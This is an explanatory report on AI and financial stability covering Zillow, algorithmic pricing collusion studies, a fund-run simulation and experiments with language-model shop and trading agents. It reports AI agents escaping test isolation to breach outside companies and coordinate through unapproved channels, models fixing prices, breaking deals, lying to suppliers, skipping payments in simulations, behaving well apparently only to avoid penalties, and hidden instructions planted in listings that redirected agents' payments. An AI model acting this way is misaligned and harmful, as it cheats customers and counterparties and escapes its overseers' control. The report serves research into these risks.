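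Zillow still paid too much for thousands of homes. Prices had risen quickly during the pandemic, and when the rise slowed in 2021, Zillow owned homes that it couldn't sell at a profit. The Wall Street Journal later reported that managers had also been trying to catch up with a rival, Opendoor, by making higher offers and buying faster. Zillow bought nearly 10,000 homes in the third quarter of 2021.

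Errors in a buyer's estimates do more harm than their average size suggests. Suppose a model values $300,000 homes at $285,000 half the time and $315,000 the other half, so its average error is zero. Owners who know what their homes are worth will accept only the high offers, so the firm overpays by $15,000 on every home it buys. A reviewer looking at one of those offers would see an estimate only 5% too high and would probably approve it.

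The losses came to light through Zillow's own results, not through an alarm. Zillow stopped making new offers in mid-October, at first citing a backlog of repairs, and on 2 November announced it would close the business. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and planned to cut a quarter of its staff. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said house prices had been far harder to forecast than the company expected.

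The failure of Zillow's home-buying business hurt shareholders and employees most, while sellers who had accepted high offers benefited. The business closed permanently, but Zillow survived and the housing market was barely affected.

Zillow wrote down about two-thirds as much as Knight lost in 45 minutes, even though people had months to intervene. A kill switch helps only if someone already knows that something is wrong. Knight's trades were absurd to anyone who looked at them, but each of Zillow's purchases was plausible and the fault showed only in the total. A language-model agent buying supplies could easily fail the same way Zillow did, because it can give a sensible reason for every order.

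### AI developers' own agents in 2026

The closest case to a live failure of highly autonomous agents happened outside markets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated. From 11 to 13 July, some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 agents took part, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel.

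Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its August technical report. It then contained the agents and later paused part of its training for two weeks. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. It halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

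In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee discussed "recent incidents" with AI agents but did not name any. It concluded that as agents took on more complex tasks with less human involvement, the risk of them acting against their developers' and users' intentions would grow, and that firms needed strong access controls and monitoring. It also judged that financial firms still made limited use of such agents in functions that matter to the whole financial system.

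This reading seems fair. The incidents are evidence that many agents can act together without anyone intending it, which the trading failures do not show. They are weaker evidence of what would happen at a bank, because they occurred in tests of cyber skills, not in attempts to run a business safely. But the developers knew their models better than any customer would, and OpenAI still took a week to recognise its own agents' work.

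### How far past recoveries can reassure

In the trading cases, someone usually had the information needed to stop the failure, but it didn't reach a control that could act on it. Knight's limit did not block any orders, and Citigroup's alerts went to people who were looking for the cause elsewhere. These faults are ordinary and fairly cheap to fix, which is encouraging. They are also evidence against assuming that firms can rely on their limits and kill switches, especially since Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and judged them adequate.

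A run of contained failures is weaker evidence about the worst case than it seems. If each of 30 comparable failures had a one in 20 chance of causing lasting damage, the chance that none would do so would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The actual record is no better a guide, because failures differ in size and few of them happened while the financial system was already in trouble. These examples leave out Danielsson's dangerous case, in which a disturbance arrives when funds are short of cash.

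Most of the software involved was also simple. A fixed program that goes wrong tends to repeat the same mistake, which is easier to spot than a learning algorithm's harmful strategy when that strategy produces healthy profits.

Recovery from a crash also depends on buyers returning. In 2010 they came back after a trading halt of only five seconds, but buyers that shared the sellers' models might stay away for longer. An outage at a common supplier, like the recent ones at Google Cloud and Microsoft that the Bank of England mentions, could also take buyers out of the market, much as the automatic pauses did in 2010. A trading halt wouldn't bring them back until the supplier had fixed the fault.

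## Simulations of learning algorithms that price and trade

Economists study how learning algorithms behave when nothing malfunctions by having them compete in simulated markets for hundreds of thousands of rounds. They can read each algorithm's strategy directly, change one setting at a time and rerun the market a thousand times, which they cannot do in a real market such as petrol retailing. In some simulations the algorithms kept prices or profits above the competitive level, and in one they withdrew their money from a sound investment fund. Whether algorithms in real markets would behave the same way depends largely on what caused this behaviour in the simulations.

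### How Q-learning works

Most of these studies use Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-run payoff of each action in each situation. The estimates sit in a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. After every action, the software changes one cell:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, π is the profit it earned and s′ is the situation it led to. The last term, the highest estimate in the row for s′, measures how promising the new situation looks. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on new experience, and δ is the discount factor on future profit. The software usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random so that it also learns about prices it would not otherwise charge.

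Suppose two shops can each charge a high or a low price. Each earns £10 a round if both charge high and £4 if both charge low. If only one charges low, it earns £13. One shop uses Q-learning with α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, remembers only the last round's prices and starts with every estimate at zero. Its rival answers a price cut by charging low for one round and then going back to high.

| Round | Last round's prices | Prices now (shop, rival) | Profit | Best estimate for the next situation | New estimate |
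|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both high | Low, high | £13 | 0 | Cutting from high: 6.5 |
| 2 | Shop low, rival high | Low, low | £4 | 0 | Staying low after a cut: 2.0 |
| 3 | Both low | High, high | £10 | 6.5 | Returning to high: 7.9 |
| 4 | Both high | High, high | £10 | 6.5 | Holding at high: 7.9 |
| 5 | Both high | High, high | £10 | 7.9 | Holding at high: 12.5 |
| 6 | Both high | Low, high | £13 | 2.0 | Cutting from high: 10.7 |

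The shop has now tried each option twice when both prices were high. Its estimates are 12.5 for holding and 10.7 for cutting, even though a cut earns £3 more on the day. The estimate for cutting is lower because a cut leads to a situation in which the shop has only ever earned £4, and the formula includes the low estimate for that situation in the estimate for cutting. If the rival kept behaving this way, the estimates would approach 100 for holding and 97.6 for cutting.

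What the shop learns depends partly on luck in the early rounds. If the rival had taken two rounds to react to the first price cut, the shop would have earned £13 twice and might have come to prefer cutting. In the published simulations the rival is learning too, so each program's best strategy changes as the other learns, and no theorem guarantees that the two will reach stable strategies.

### Two sellers and fifteen prices

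The best-known simulation is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two programs set prices for sellers of similar products, so a seller that charges more than its rival loses some but not all of its customers. In each round, both programs choose one of 15 prices at the same time. Each program receives its own profit and the two prices from the previous round. There are 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so each program uses a table of 3,375 cells, one for each price it could choose after each pair. The programs have no information about demand, cannot communicate, and have no instructions to cooperate.

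The 15 prices run from a little below the competitive price to a little above the monopoly price. The competitive price is the one at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both products would charge. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) rebuilt the same market in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* and put the competitive price at 1.473 and the monopoly price at 1.925, for a product that costs 1 to make.

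Calvano and colleagues measure the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of 0 means that the sellers earn the competitive profit, and 1 means that they earn the monopoly profit. In this market, a seller earns about 0.223 a round under competition and 0.338 under monopoly, so a profit gain of 85% means about 44% more profit than under competition.

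The two programs achieved an average gain of 85% at the settings that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely. The researchers also ran 1,000 sessions at each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, where the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%, and then varied the market.

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
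| One seller with a quarter of the other's costs | 71% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| A rival that enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| Programs that care little about the future (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

The figure for short-sighted programs is close to what competition would produce, because rounding alone, from the competitive price up to the nearest available price, gives a gain of about 12%.

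To find out what kept prices up, the researchers waited until both programs' strategies had stopped changing. They then forced one program to cut its price for a single round and let both follow their learned strategies afterward. The rival cut its own price in the next round. From a starting point of 1.78, for example, the rival's price dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of the forced cut. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the discounted profit of the program that made it in more than 95% of sessions, typically by 3 or 4%.

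Calvano and colleagues took this as punishment and concluded that their programs had learned to collude, not just to charge high prices. Programs without memory, which can't punish a rival's price cut, priced almost competitively in their simulated market. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price slightly, both programs' prices fell below that level before recovering, which looks more like a price war than a steady return to the earlier prices.

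### What holds the price up

A high price can also persist because neither program has found the price cut that would raise its profit. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that Calvano and his co-authors later named the two cases "genuine" and "spurious" collusion. It also reports that Abada and Lambin (2023) attributed the high prices to imperfect exploration rather than clever software.

One source of such mistakes is the formula itself, which updates only the estimate for the price the program charged, so the estimates for other prices become outdated. If a program tried a low price early on, when its rival was pricing at random, it may never learn that the same price would now be profitable. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes simulations in which Asker and co-authors traced collusive behaviour to this feature. Their programs had no memory, so they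 could not have been punishing each other. The paper also describes another study's proof that the high prices disappear if the software updates its estimates for the prices it didn't charge as well.

The response to a forced price cut doesn't prove that the algorithms use a punishment scheme either. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Den Boer and co-authors showed that strategies without one can produce the same fall and recovery in prices. Ruling this out would require checking every way of departing from the high price, which Den Boer and co-authors managed to do for markets with two prices.

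Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran such a check with 15. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs, switched the learning off and repeated the forced price cut. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and a one-round cut was unprofitable in 92% of them, much as in the original. Then they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. A rival defending high prices would have no obvious reason to respond by cutting its own price, but it did so in 960 pairs.

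Their explanation is that, with learning off, the last two prices fully determine the next two, so each of the 225 situations always leads to the same next one. In 89% of pairs of programs, every starting situation eventually led to the same pair of prices or the same short cycle, so prices would have come back after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had reported nearly the same figure, 92% of sessions, and took it as a sign that the programs were good at restarting cooperation. The two teams therefore disagree mostly about what to call the programs' behavior.

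The studies do disagree about whether cheating is profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible reply to each program's fixed strategy. This reply, which could involve repeated price cuts timed around the rival's reactions, would have raised profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one program could have earned more. Calvano and colleagues had found that neither program could do better in about half their sessions, and that the average loss was only 0.2%. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret that test as covering only single departures from a strategy, not long sequences of them. Five pairs trained in the original way, until their strategies stopped changing, still missed out on 10.4% in profit.

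Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired each program with a hand-written rule that charged a high price until the program undercut it once, then switched permanently to the competitive price. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs had undercut the rule and lost the chance to keep prices high.

This evidence makes it hard to argue that the programs learned a general rule for punishing cheats, though what they learned does deter the simplest kind of cheating and is more than an accident. The distinction matters because a cleverer competitor has no reason to cut a price held up by the threat of retaliation, but if the price is high because nobody has tried the right cut, a competitor with better software can take the 17.5%, and customers benefit. That figure assumes that the other program never adapts, but a seller losing money to a rival every day would probably retrain its program.

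### From the simulation to a shop

Calvano and colleagues report that, with mid-range settings, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to learn. That would take about eight years at one round every five minutes, and more than 2,300 years for the kitchen retailer that reprices its kettle every night.

Prices start to rise well before learning ends, and a firm can train its software on a computer in seconds before using it. But what a program learns with one partner is nearly useless with another. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with ones they had not trained with, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, but in a real market the programs would have to relearn at live prices. Relearning over 50,000 rounds of five minutes each would take almost six months. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that when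 learning was switched off, prices dropped most of the way to the competitive level and stayed there.

Better software may overcome the slow learning seen in the original demonstration. Q-learning treats prices of £1.50 and £1.51 as unrelated, so it has to learn about each from scratch. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested algorithms that exploit the similarity between neighbouring prices. In some runs, they learned collusive strategies much faster than Calvano's programs, and each program's strategy was the best reply to the other's. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the earlier literature, describes a version of Q-learning built on a neural network that also learned to collude sooner but ended up with lower profits.

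The results also depend on seemingly technical choices. In a replication by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, increasing the number of possible prices from 15 to 100 lowered the average price from about 64% to 24% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels. In Calvano and colleagues' market, a price at the 24% level would give a profit gain of about 37%, but they had found a gain of 70% with 100 prices. The most likely reason for the gap is the length of training, because Calvano and colleagues ran their programs until the strategies settled, while the replication stopped after two million rounds. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude at all.

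Adding a second decision can reverse the result. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Q-learning programs that set prices and also bid for advertising settled on prices below the competitive level. Zhao and Berman prove that, under some conditions, even two sellers who openly colluded on both prices and bids would charge less than the competitive price, because they would no longer bid up each other's advertising costs.

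One convincing simulation is enough to show that software can arrive at high prices without an agreement or an instruction. Simulations can't show how often this happens in live markets, because the researchers choose the algorithm, the rival and the demand. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* notes that there is no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. The rise in German petrol-station margins is at least compatible with this kind of learning. In an article for competition lawyers, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues call algorithmic collusion a real risk but say its seriousness is still hard to judge, and later work hasn't made judging it much easier.

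Calvano and colleagues also list what their market leaves out. Sellers' costs never change unexpectedly, so a price cut is always a departure from the pattern rather than a response to cheaper supplies. Both sellers use the same kind of algorithm, which may help them coordinate.

### Traders who hold back

Time is less of an obstacle in financial markets, where software can go through millions of rounds in days or hours. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a financial market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Yang (2025), discussing the paper at a workshop, explained that the traders are Q-learning programs in a repeated version of a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle. They have information about an asset's value that others don't. The more they buy, the further the price moves towards that value and the less they earn on each share.

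Suppose two traders know that a share priced at £100 is worth £110, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by £1. If each maximises its own profit, each buys about 3,333 shares, the price rises to £106.67 and each makes about £11,100. If both hold back and buy 2,500, the price rises only to £105 and each makes £12,500. Either could then make about £14,100 by buying 3,750 while the other still bought 2,500, so they won't both keep holding back unless something gives them a reason to.

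Dou and colleagues found that their trading programs sustained collusion and earned more than they would have under competition, without any agreement or communication. One of the two ways they did this was a strategy triggered by the price. A program can't see its rivals' orders, but an unexpectedly large price move suggests that a rival has stopped holding back, and the others respond by trading aggressively too. This works only if the price reveals what rivals did. The programs learned the strategy when there was little random buying and selling by other people and when many of the other investors did not react to information.

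Under other conditions, the programs earned their extra profit through a learning mistake that the paper calls over-pruning. When a program places a large order and random trading moves the price against it, the program loses money. It then lowers its estimate of what large orders earn and stops placing them, although they would have made money on average. Because every program makes this mistake, they all trade too little and all profit. The programs don't punish one another, so this isn't collusion by the strict definition. It also doesn't require the programs to be sophisticated.

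In both cases prices become less informative. In the example, the price moves two-thirds of the way to the share's true value when the traders compete and half of the way when they hold back. People who rely on the price, such as a pension fund buying shares or a company deciding whether to issue them, would have a worse estimate of the share's value. This does steady harm to the economy, unlike the sudden harm of a crash. The paper's abstract describes the effect on efficiency but doesn't give its size.

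Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so a paper that rules out agreement and intent can't be about collusion. He has a point about the word, and the definition matters in court, but the price would be no more accurate if the behaviour were called something else.

### Leaving a fund or staying in

A learning mistake that makes traders richer in one market can make investors poorer in another. *Ex Machina*, a working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues that the European Central Bank published in May 2026, simulates a fund whose investors can take their money out early, a version of Danielsson's choice between running and staying. It compares Q-learning investors with language-model investors. The views in the paper are the researchers' own.

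The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 have to decide. Anyone who leaves gets 1. To pay them, the fund has to sell 1.25 of its assets for every 1 it hands over, and the loss falls on those who stay. If W investors leave, each one who stays receives

2θ · (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ, from 0.4 to 1 in the experiments, measures how good the fund's investments are. Below θ = 0.5, leaving is best whatever the others do. Above about 0.77, staying is. In between it depends on the others. At θ = 0.6, for example, staying pays more than 1 if fewer than 20 others leave and less than 1 if more than 20 do.

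The Q-learning investors practised for 500,000 rounds, in 25 runs. Their learning formula had no term for future profit, since each round stood alone. The language-model investors were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1 model. Each received a description of the fund, including the payoff formula, and made one decision. The researchers repeated this three times.

Both groups did what theory predicts when the fund was clearly bad or clearly good. In between, the Q-learning investors all left below θ = 0.56 and all stayed above it. The language-model investors split because they predicted one another's choices differently, even though they had the same model, the same instructions and a setting that minimizes randomness. Some predicted that everyone would settle on the best joint outcome and stayed, while others left because they predicted the worst outcome or thought the rest were as likely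 to leave as to stay.

Anand and colleagues then changed the fund so that θ became the probability of success. A successful fund paid as if θ were 1, and a failed one paid nothing to those who stayed. The average payoff didn't change, so investors who cared only about averages should have behaved as before. The language models did, but the Q-learning investors left when the chance of success was below about 85%, well above the point at which staying is the better choice on average whatever anyone else does.

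The researchers call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that once sat on a hot stove and now won't sit on a cold one. Suppose the chance of success is 80% and nobody leaves, so staying is worth 1.6 on average, and an investor has learned this value. Each failure cuts its estimate by a tenth, so five failures in a row bring it down to 0.94, below the certain 1 from leaving. The chance that any given five rounds all fail is only one in 3,125, but it is bound to happen in a long enough simulation. By then the investor has almost stopped experimenting, so it leaves and never corrects its estimate. Each failure also hits everyone still in the fund at once, which helps explain why they all leave.

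When a failed fund paid back 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average payoff unchanged, the Q-learning investors no longer left when staying was clearly better. Slower learning only delayed the departures. Constant experimentation would give the investors more accurate estimates, but the researchers consider it unrealistic because experiments cost money.

These results complicate the argument that shared AI models cause correlated selling. The Q-learning investors shared no model and no data beyond the fund's results, yet they left the fund together because they applied the same learning rule to the same losses. The language-model investors shared a model but did not act alike. But when the researchers hid θ and gave each investor a slightly different private estimate of it, all 30 language models in one run reasoned in the same way, each expecting the others to leave if their estimates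 fell below some threshold. Sixteen left and 14 stayed, only because their estimates differed. If all 30 had bought their estimate from the same data vendor, they might well have moved together.

The comparison wasn't quite even, because the researchers gave the language models the payoff formula, while the Q-learning investors had to discover it from wins and losses. Fewer language models left when the researchers removed every mention of funds and investing from the instructions. They used one model from 2025 and did not let it learn from repeated rounds.

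They also never mixed the two kinds of investor or added human investors. A real fund would have all three, along with outside buyers who might pay a fair price for the assets it had to sell. The simulation has no such buyers, and the fund loses a fifth of the value of everything it sells, however good its investments are.

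## Experiments with language-model agents that buy, sell and trade

The language models in the simulated fund each made one decision and had no tools. Other researchers have given language-model agents a shop, a marketplace or a trading account and let them act for weeks or a simulated year. The agents have improved quickly. In early 2025, one lost money selling goods from an office fridge. By the summer of 2026, the best ones made money in simulated competition, partly by lying to suppliers and breaking price-fixing deals with rivals. But in most of these experiments, the money was imaginary or people handled the purchases.

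### A shop in an office

In early 2025 an agent built on Anthropic's language model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for a month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers by text message. Customers paid real money, but the supply chain was partly staged. Andon Labs, an AI safety company that ran the experiment with Anthropic, acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, and its staff restocked the shelves.

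The agent lost money on decisions that nobody had to approve. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online for $15, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes, an office craze, for less than it had paid. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up 99% of its business by one customer's estimate. When that customer questioned the discount, the agent said it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days. For a time it also told people to pay into an account that didn't exist.

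Anthropic blamed the first phase's problems on a lack of good tools and on the model's training to be helpful, which made it too willing to agree to requests. The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used newer Claude models, ran for several months and expanded to New York and London. The agent could now see what each item had cost, and Anthropic told it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weekly losses became rare. But Anthropic still gave the agent no means of payment, so it had to go through a person to buy anything.

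Anthropic also added a second agent, acting as chief executive, to approve the first one's financial decisions. It refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. Property managers who used RealPage's software reportedly accepted its recommended rents at about the same rate.

The two agents ran on the same underlying model and made many of the same mistakes. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price agreed in advance, both were ready to go ahead until a member of staff told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A firm that replaces human approval with a second AI system could easily have the same problem. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its orders wrong. If a checker catches nine in ten of these errors, 0.5% of all orders go through with a mistake. If the checker misses half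 of the errors because it makes the same mistakes as the agent, and catches nine in ten of the rest, 2.75% do.

Customers who wanted to cause trouble were harder to handle than ordinary ones. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists test the system in their newsroom, where the agents started with $1,000. Futurism reports that the agents ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. Most vending machine customers don't try to get free things, as the reporters did, but an agent that buys for a large firm would attract people with stronger motives.

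Andon Labs has since run experiments with slightly higher stakes. *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that agents made all the business decisions for seven real vending machines, though the company's staff could help with ordering and restocking. In April 2026 the company opened a boutique in San Francisco with an agent as shopkeeper, a starting budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease.

### Collusion between pricing agents

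In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) provided the first evidence that language models could keep prices high. They put agents based on GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, into the kind of simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. In each of 300 rounds, the agents set prices, saw the results and left themselves written notes for the next round. They couldn't message each other, and nobody told them to collude.

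Prices still settled above the competitive level, and far sooner than the 850,000 or so rounds that Q-learning needed. Part of the reason seems to be that the agents priced to avoid a price war. Unlike a Q-learning program, which can learn about price wars only from its own pricing rounds, a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about them.

The wording of the instructions also changed the prices. Both versions included the goal of maximising long-run profit. One added a warning not to undermine profitability, and the other added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. Prices were higher with the warning. A manager could write either sentence without thinking of collusion, and an investigator would find nothing incriminating in it.

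Andon Labs' Vending-Bench tests newer models on a longer and messier task. In the current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, and some of its suppliers try to cheat it. The agent buys, sets prices and negotiates without approval, and none of the money is real. The score is the average final bank balance across five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000.

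In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Vending-Bench, the agents can email their rivals, so they can fix prices openly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every price-fixing deal. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, but GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal but later considered offering a rival a deal that could pass as "market stabilization".

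In other simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that wide would still appear about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence that Fable 5 is more inclined to collude. The results show more clearly that both models will form cartels in this kind of test. Despite colluding, Fable 5 finished the Arena runs behind both competitors.

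In the newest results, from July 2026, Andon Labs matched Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Opus 5 ended with an average of $11,182, which TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) calls a record. The $63,000 estimate is for an agent working alone, so it isn't a fair comparison for this test, where each machine had two competitors nearby.

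Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that one model, Sol, proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026), the models were all paying $1.50 for a bottle. Sol suggested that none of them charge less than $2.15, and once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. This reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64, so selling 2% more bottles would be enough to raise its profit.

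According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Andon Labs counted 11 agreements broken by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. The figures don't include how many agreements each model made. In one case, Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut it. Such betrayals are good for customers, and they suggest that a cartel of selfish agents may be no more stable than one of selfish people, at least when only a promise holds it together.

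Without being told to, Opus 5 also became a wholesaler and offered its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. This is a stronger method than a promise, because a rival that depends on a competitor for cheap stock has a continuing reason to charge what the competitor wants. Fable 5 had planned something similar. Both models also lied to suppliers about having better offers elsewhere.

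### Do the models know it is a game?

Anthropic reported in late July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, five days before Andon Labs published its results. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic used its standard audits and Andon Labs had the model compete for profit. Andon had instructed an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

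A model may also behave worse because it recognizes that no real people will be harmed. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. If that explains most of the misconduct, the tests overstate how much would occur in a real shop. But a model can also behave well because it recognizes a possible test. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that when Opus 4.8 turned down unethical actions, it seemed to do so to avoid bad consequences rather than on ethical grounds. It declined one chance to collude because it judged this risky and probably against the rules. If avoiding penalties was the motive, good conduct in the simulation would be poor evidence that the model would behave well where it expected none.

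Behavior has varied among newer models, with no steady improvement or decline. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, refused to collude and gave ethical reasons. Andon Labs found deception and power-seeking in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, less of both in Opus 4.8, and more again in Fable 5. Opus 4.8 made less money than its predecessor, so a firm that chose its agent by profit alone could end up with one of the less honest models, although Fable 5 did poorly on both profit and honesty.

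Changing the instructions may not be enough to change this behaviour. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, put groups of six agents into simulated worlds where they had to earn "energy" to keep operating. Deleting the instruction to survive made little difference to how often agents helped others who were running out. When the researchers kept the energy balances but removed their consequences, transfers between agents fell from 41 to one. Each comparison used only four worlds, and the agents were solving cybersecurity puzzles, not selling drinks. Still, the result suggests that a rule enforced outside the model, such as a price ceiling, would change behaviour more than a request to price fairly.

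### Agents on both sides of a sale

When agents represent both customers and sellers, competition depends partly on how the customers' agents choose. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to test this. Each customer's agent searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for one of their offers, with no person involved. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

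The researchers gave each purchase a score, U = V × F − P, where V is the value to the customer of getting what they asked for, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. They set V at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, V is $40, so a customer who pays $18 for one with the outdoor seating they wanted scores 40 − 18 = 22. A customer who pays $15 for a meal without it scores 0 − 15 = −15. The agents therefore had to ask about any requirements that the listings didn't cover.

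When the search returned the three best matches for each request, the stronger agents brought customers' total score close to the maximum. When it returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which the researchers had set to do very little reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

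All of the models were instructed to find the lowest price that met the customer's needs, but they chose the first offer they received in 60 to 100% of cases and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that a fast reply was worth 10 to 30 times as much as a better offer. If one restaurant offers a meal for $20 within a second and another offers the same meal for $16 four seconds later, the second gains almost nothing from being cheaper. Businesses would then spend money on faster replies and have little reason to cut prices.

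Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba all had the same bias, so agents can behave alike even when their models come from different suppliers. A deployer could correct the bias fairly easily by adding a rule outside the model that blocks payment until three offers have arrived or a minute has passed. But the deployer would first have to notice the bias, which is hard because each purchase looks reasonable on its own.

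The researchers also had some businesses cheat by claiming fake awards, inventing reviews, spreading rumours of food poisoning at rivals, or hiding text in their descriptions disguised as a system instruction to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were more vulnerable, and the hidden instructions often led them to send all their payments to the cheating business.

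In Project Deal, published in April 2026, Anthropic ran a similar market with real goods. Each of 69 employees had a Claude agent to buy and sell personal belongings for them. The employees said what they wanted, and the agents haggled and closed deals without checking back. The deals totalled about $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards. Anthropic also ran versions in which some employees had a stronger model than others. Those with the stronger model did better, and those with the weaker one generally didn't notice.

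In a market like that, a customer with a poor agent would have no obvious reason to complain or switch. The sums were trivial because the participants were colleagues trading spare possessions, but the same small disadvantage on every household purchase would add up.

### Trading accounts

In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the research company Nof1, six leading language models each received $10,000 in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives without human approval. They had the same instructions and market data, and could only open a long or short position, hold it or close it (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026, *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*). Over about two and a half weeks in autumn 2025, two models made money and four lost money.

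The contest was too short to rank the models, as Nof1 itself cautions, but it is more useful as evidence of how differently they traded. Given identical instructions and data, the models took different amounts of risk, traded at different rates and held positions for different lengths of time. Small changes to the instructions also changed their behaviour. The contest couldn't test whether one agent's selling would set off another's, because $10,000 is far too little to move a large market.

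Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested herding among language models for the US Federal Reserve. They gave the models a classic laboratory experiment in which traders act one after another and each has some private information about an asset. No real money was at stake.

In a simple example of herding, an asset is worth either £100 or nothing, with equal odds, and each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. If the first two traders buy because their hints point to £100, the price should rise from £50 to about £84. A third trader whose hint points to nothing should value the asset at £70 and sell, but is herding if they buy because the others did.

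Hansen and Lee found that the language models relied more on their own information, and followed the crowd less, than people had in the original studies. This suggests that AI advice could make bubbles less likely. But the models could be induced to herd when their instructions explicitly guided them to maximise profit and following others was the profitable choice.

The experiment covers only one reason traders might all buy or all sell. Each model received its own hint, so it doesn't cover agents that sell together because they have the same news or advice.

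In an exercise that used no real money, MarketWatch had two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models classify past market conditions and choose investments based on those classifications, following a method from JPMorgan. Naja and colleagues report that the four models' portfolios were similar but not identical, and that a model sometimes gave different answers when asked again. Because the data were historical, the models may also have recognised events such as the 2008 crisis and used prior knowledge of what followed.

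### A vendor tests its own traders

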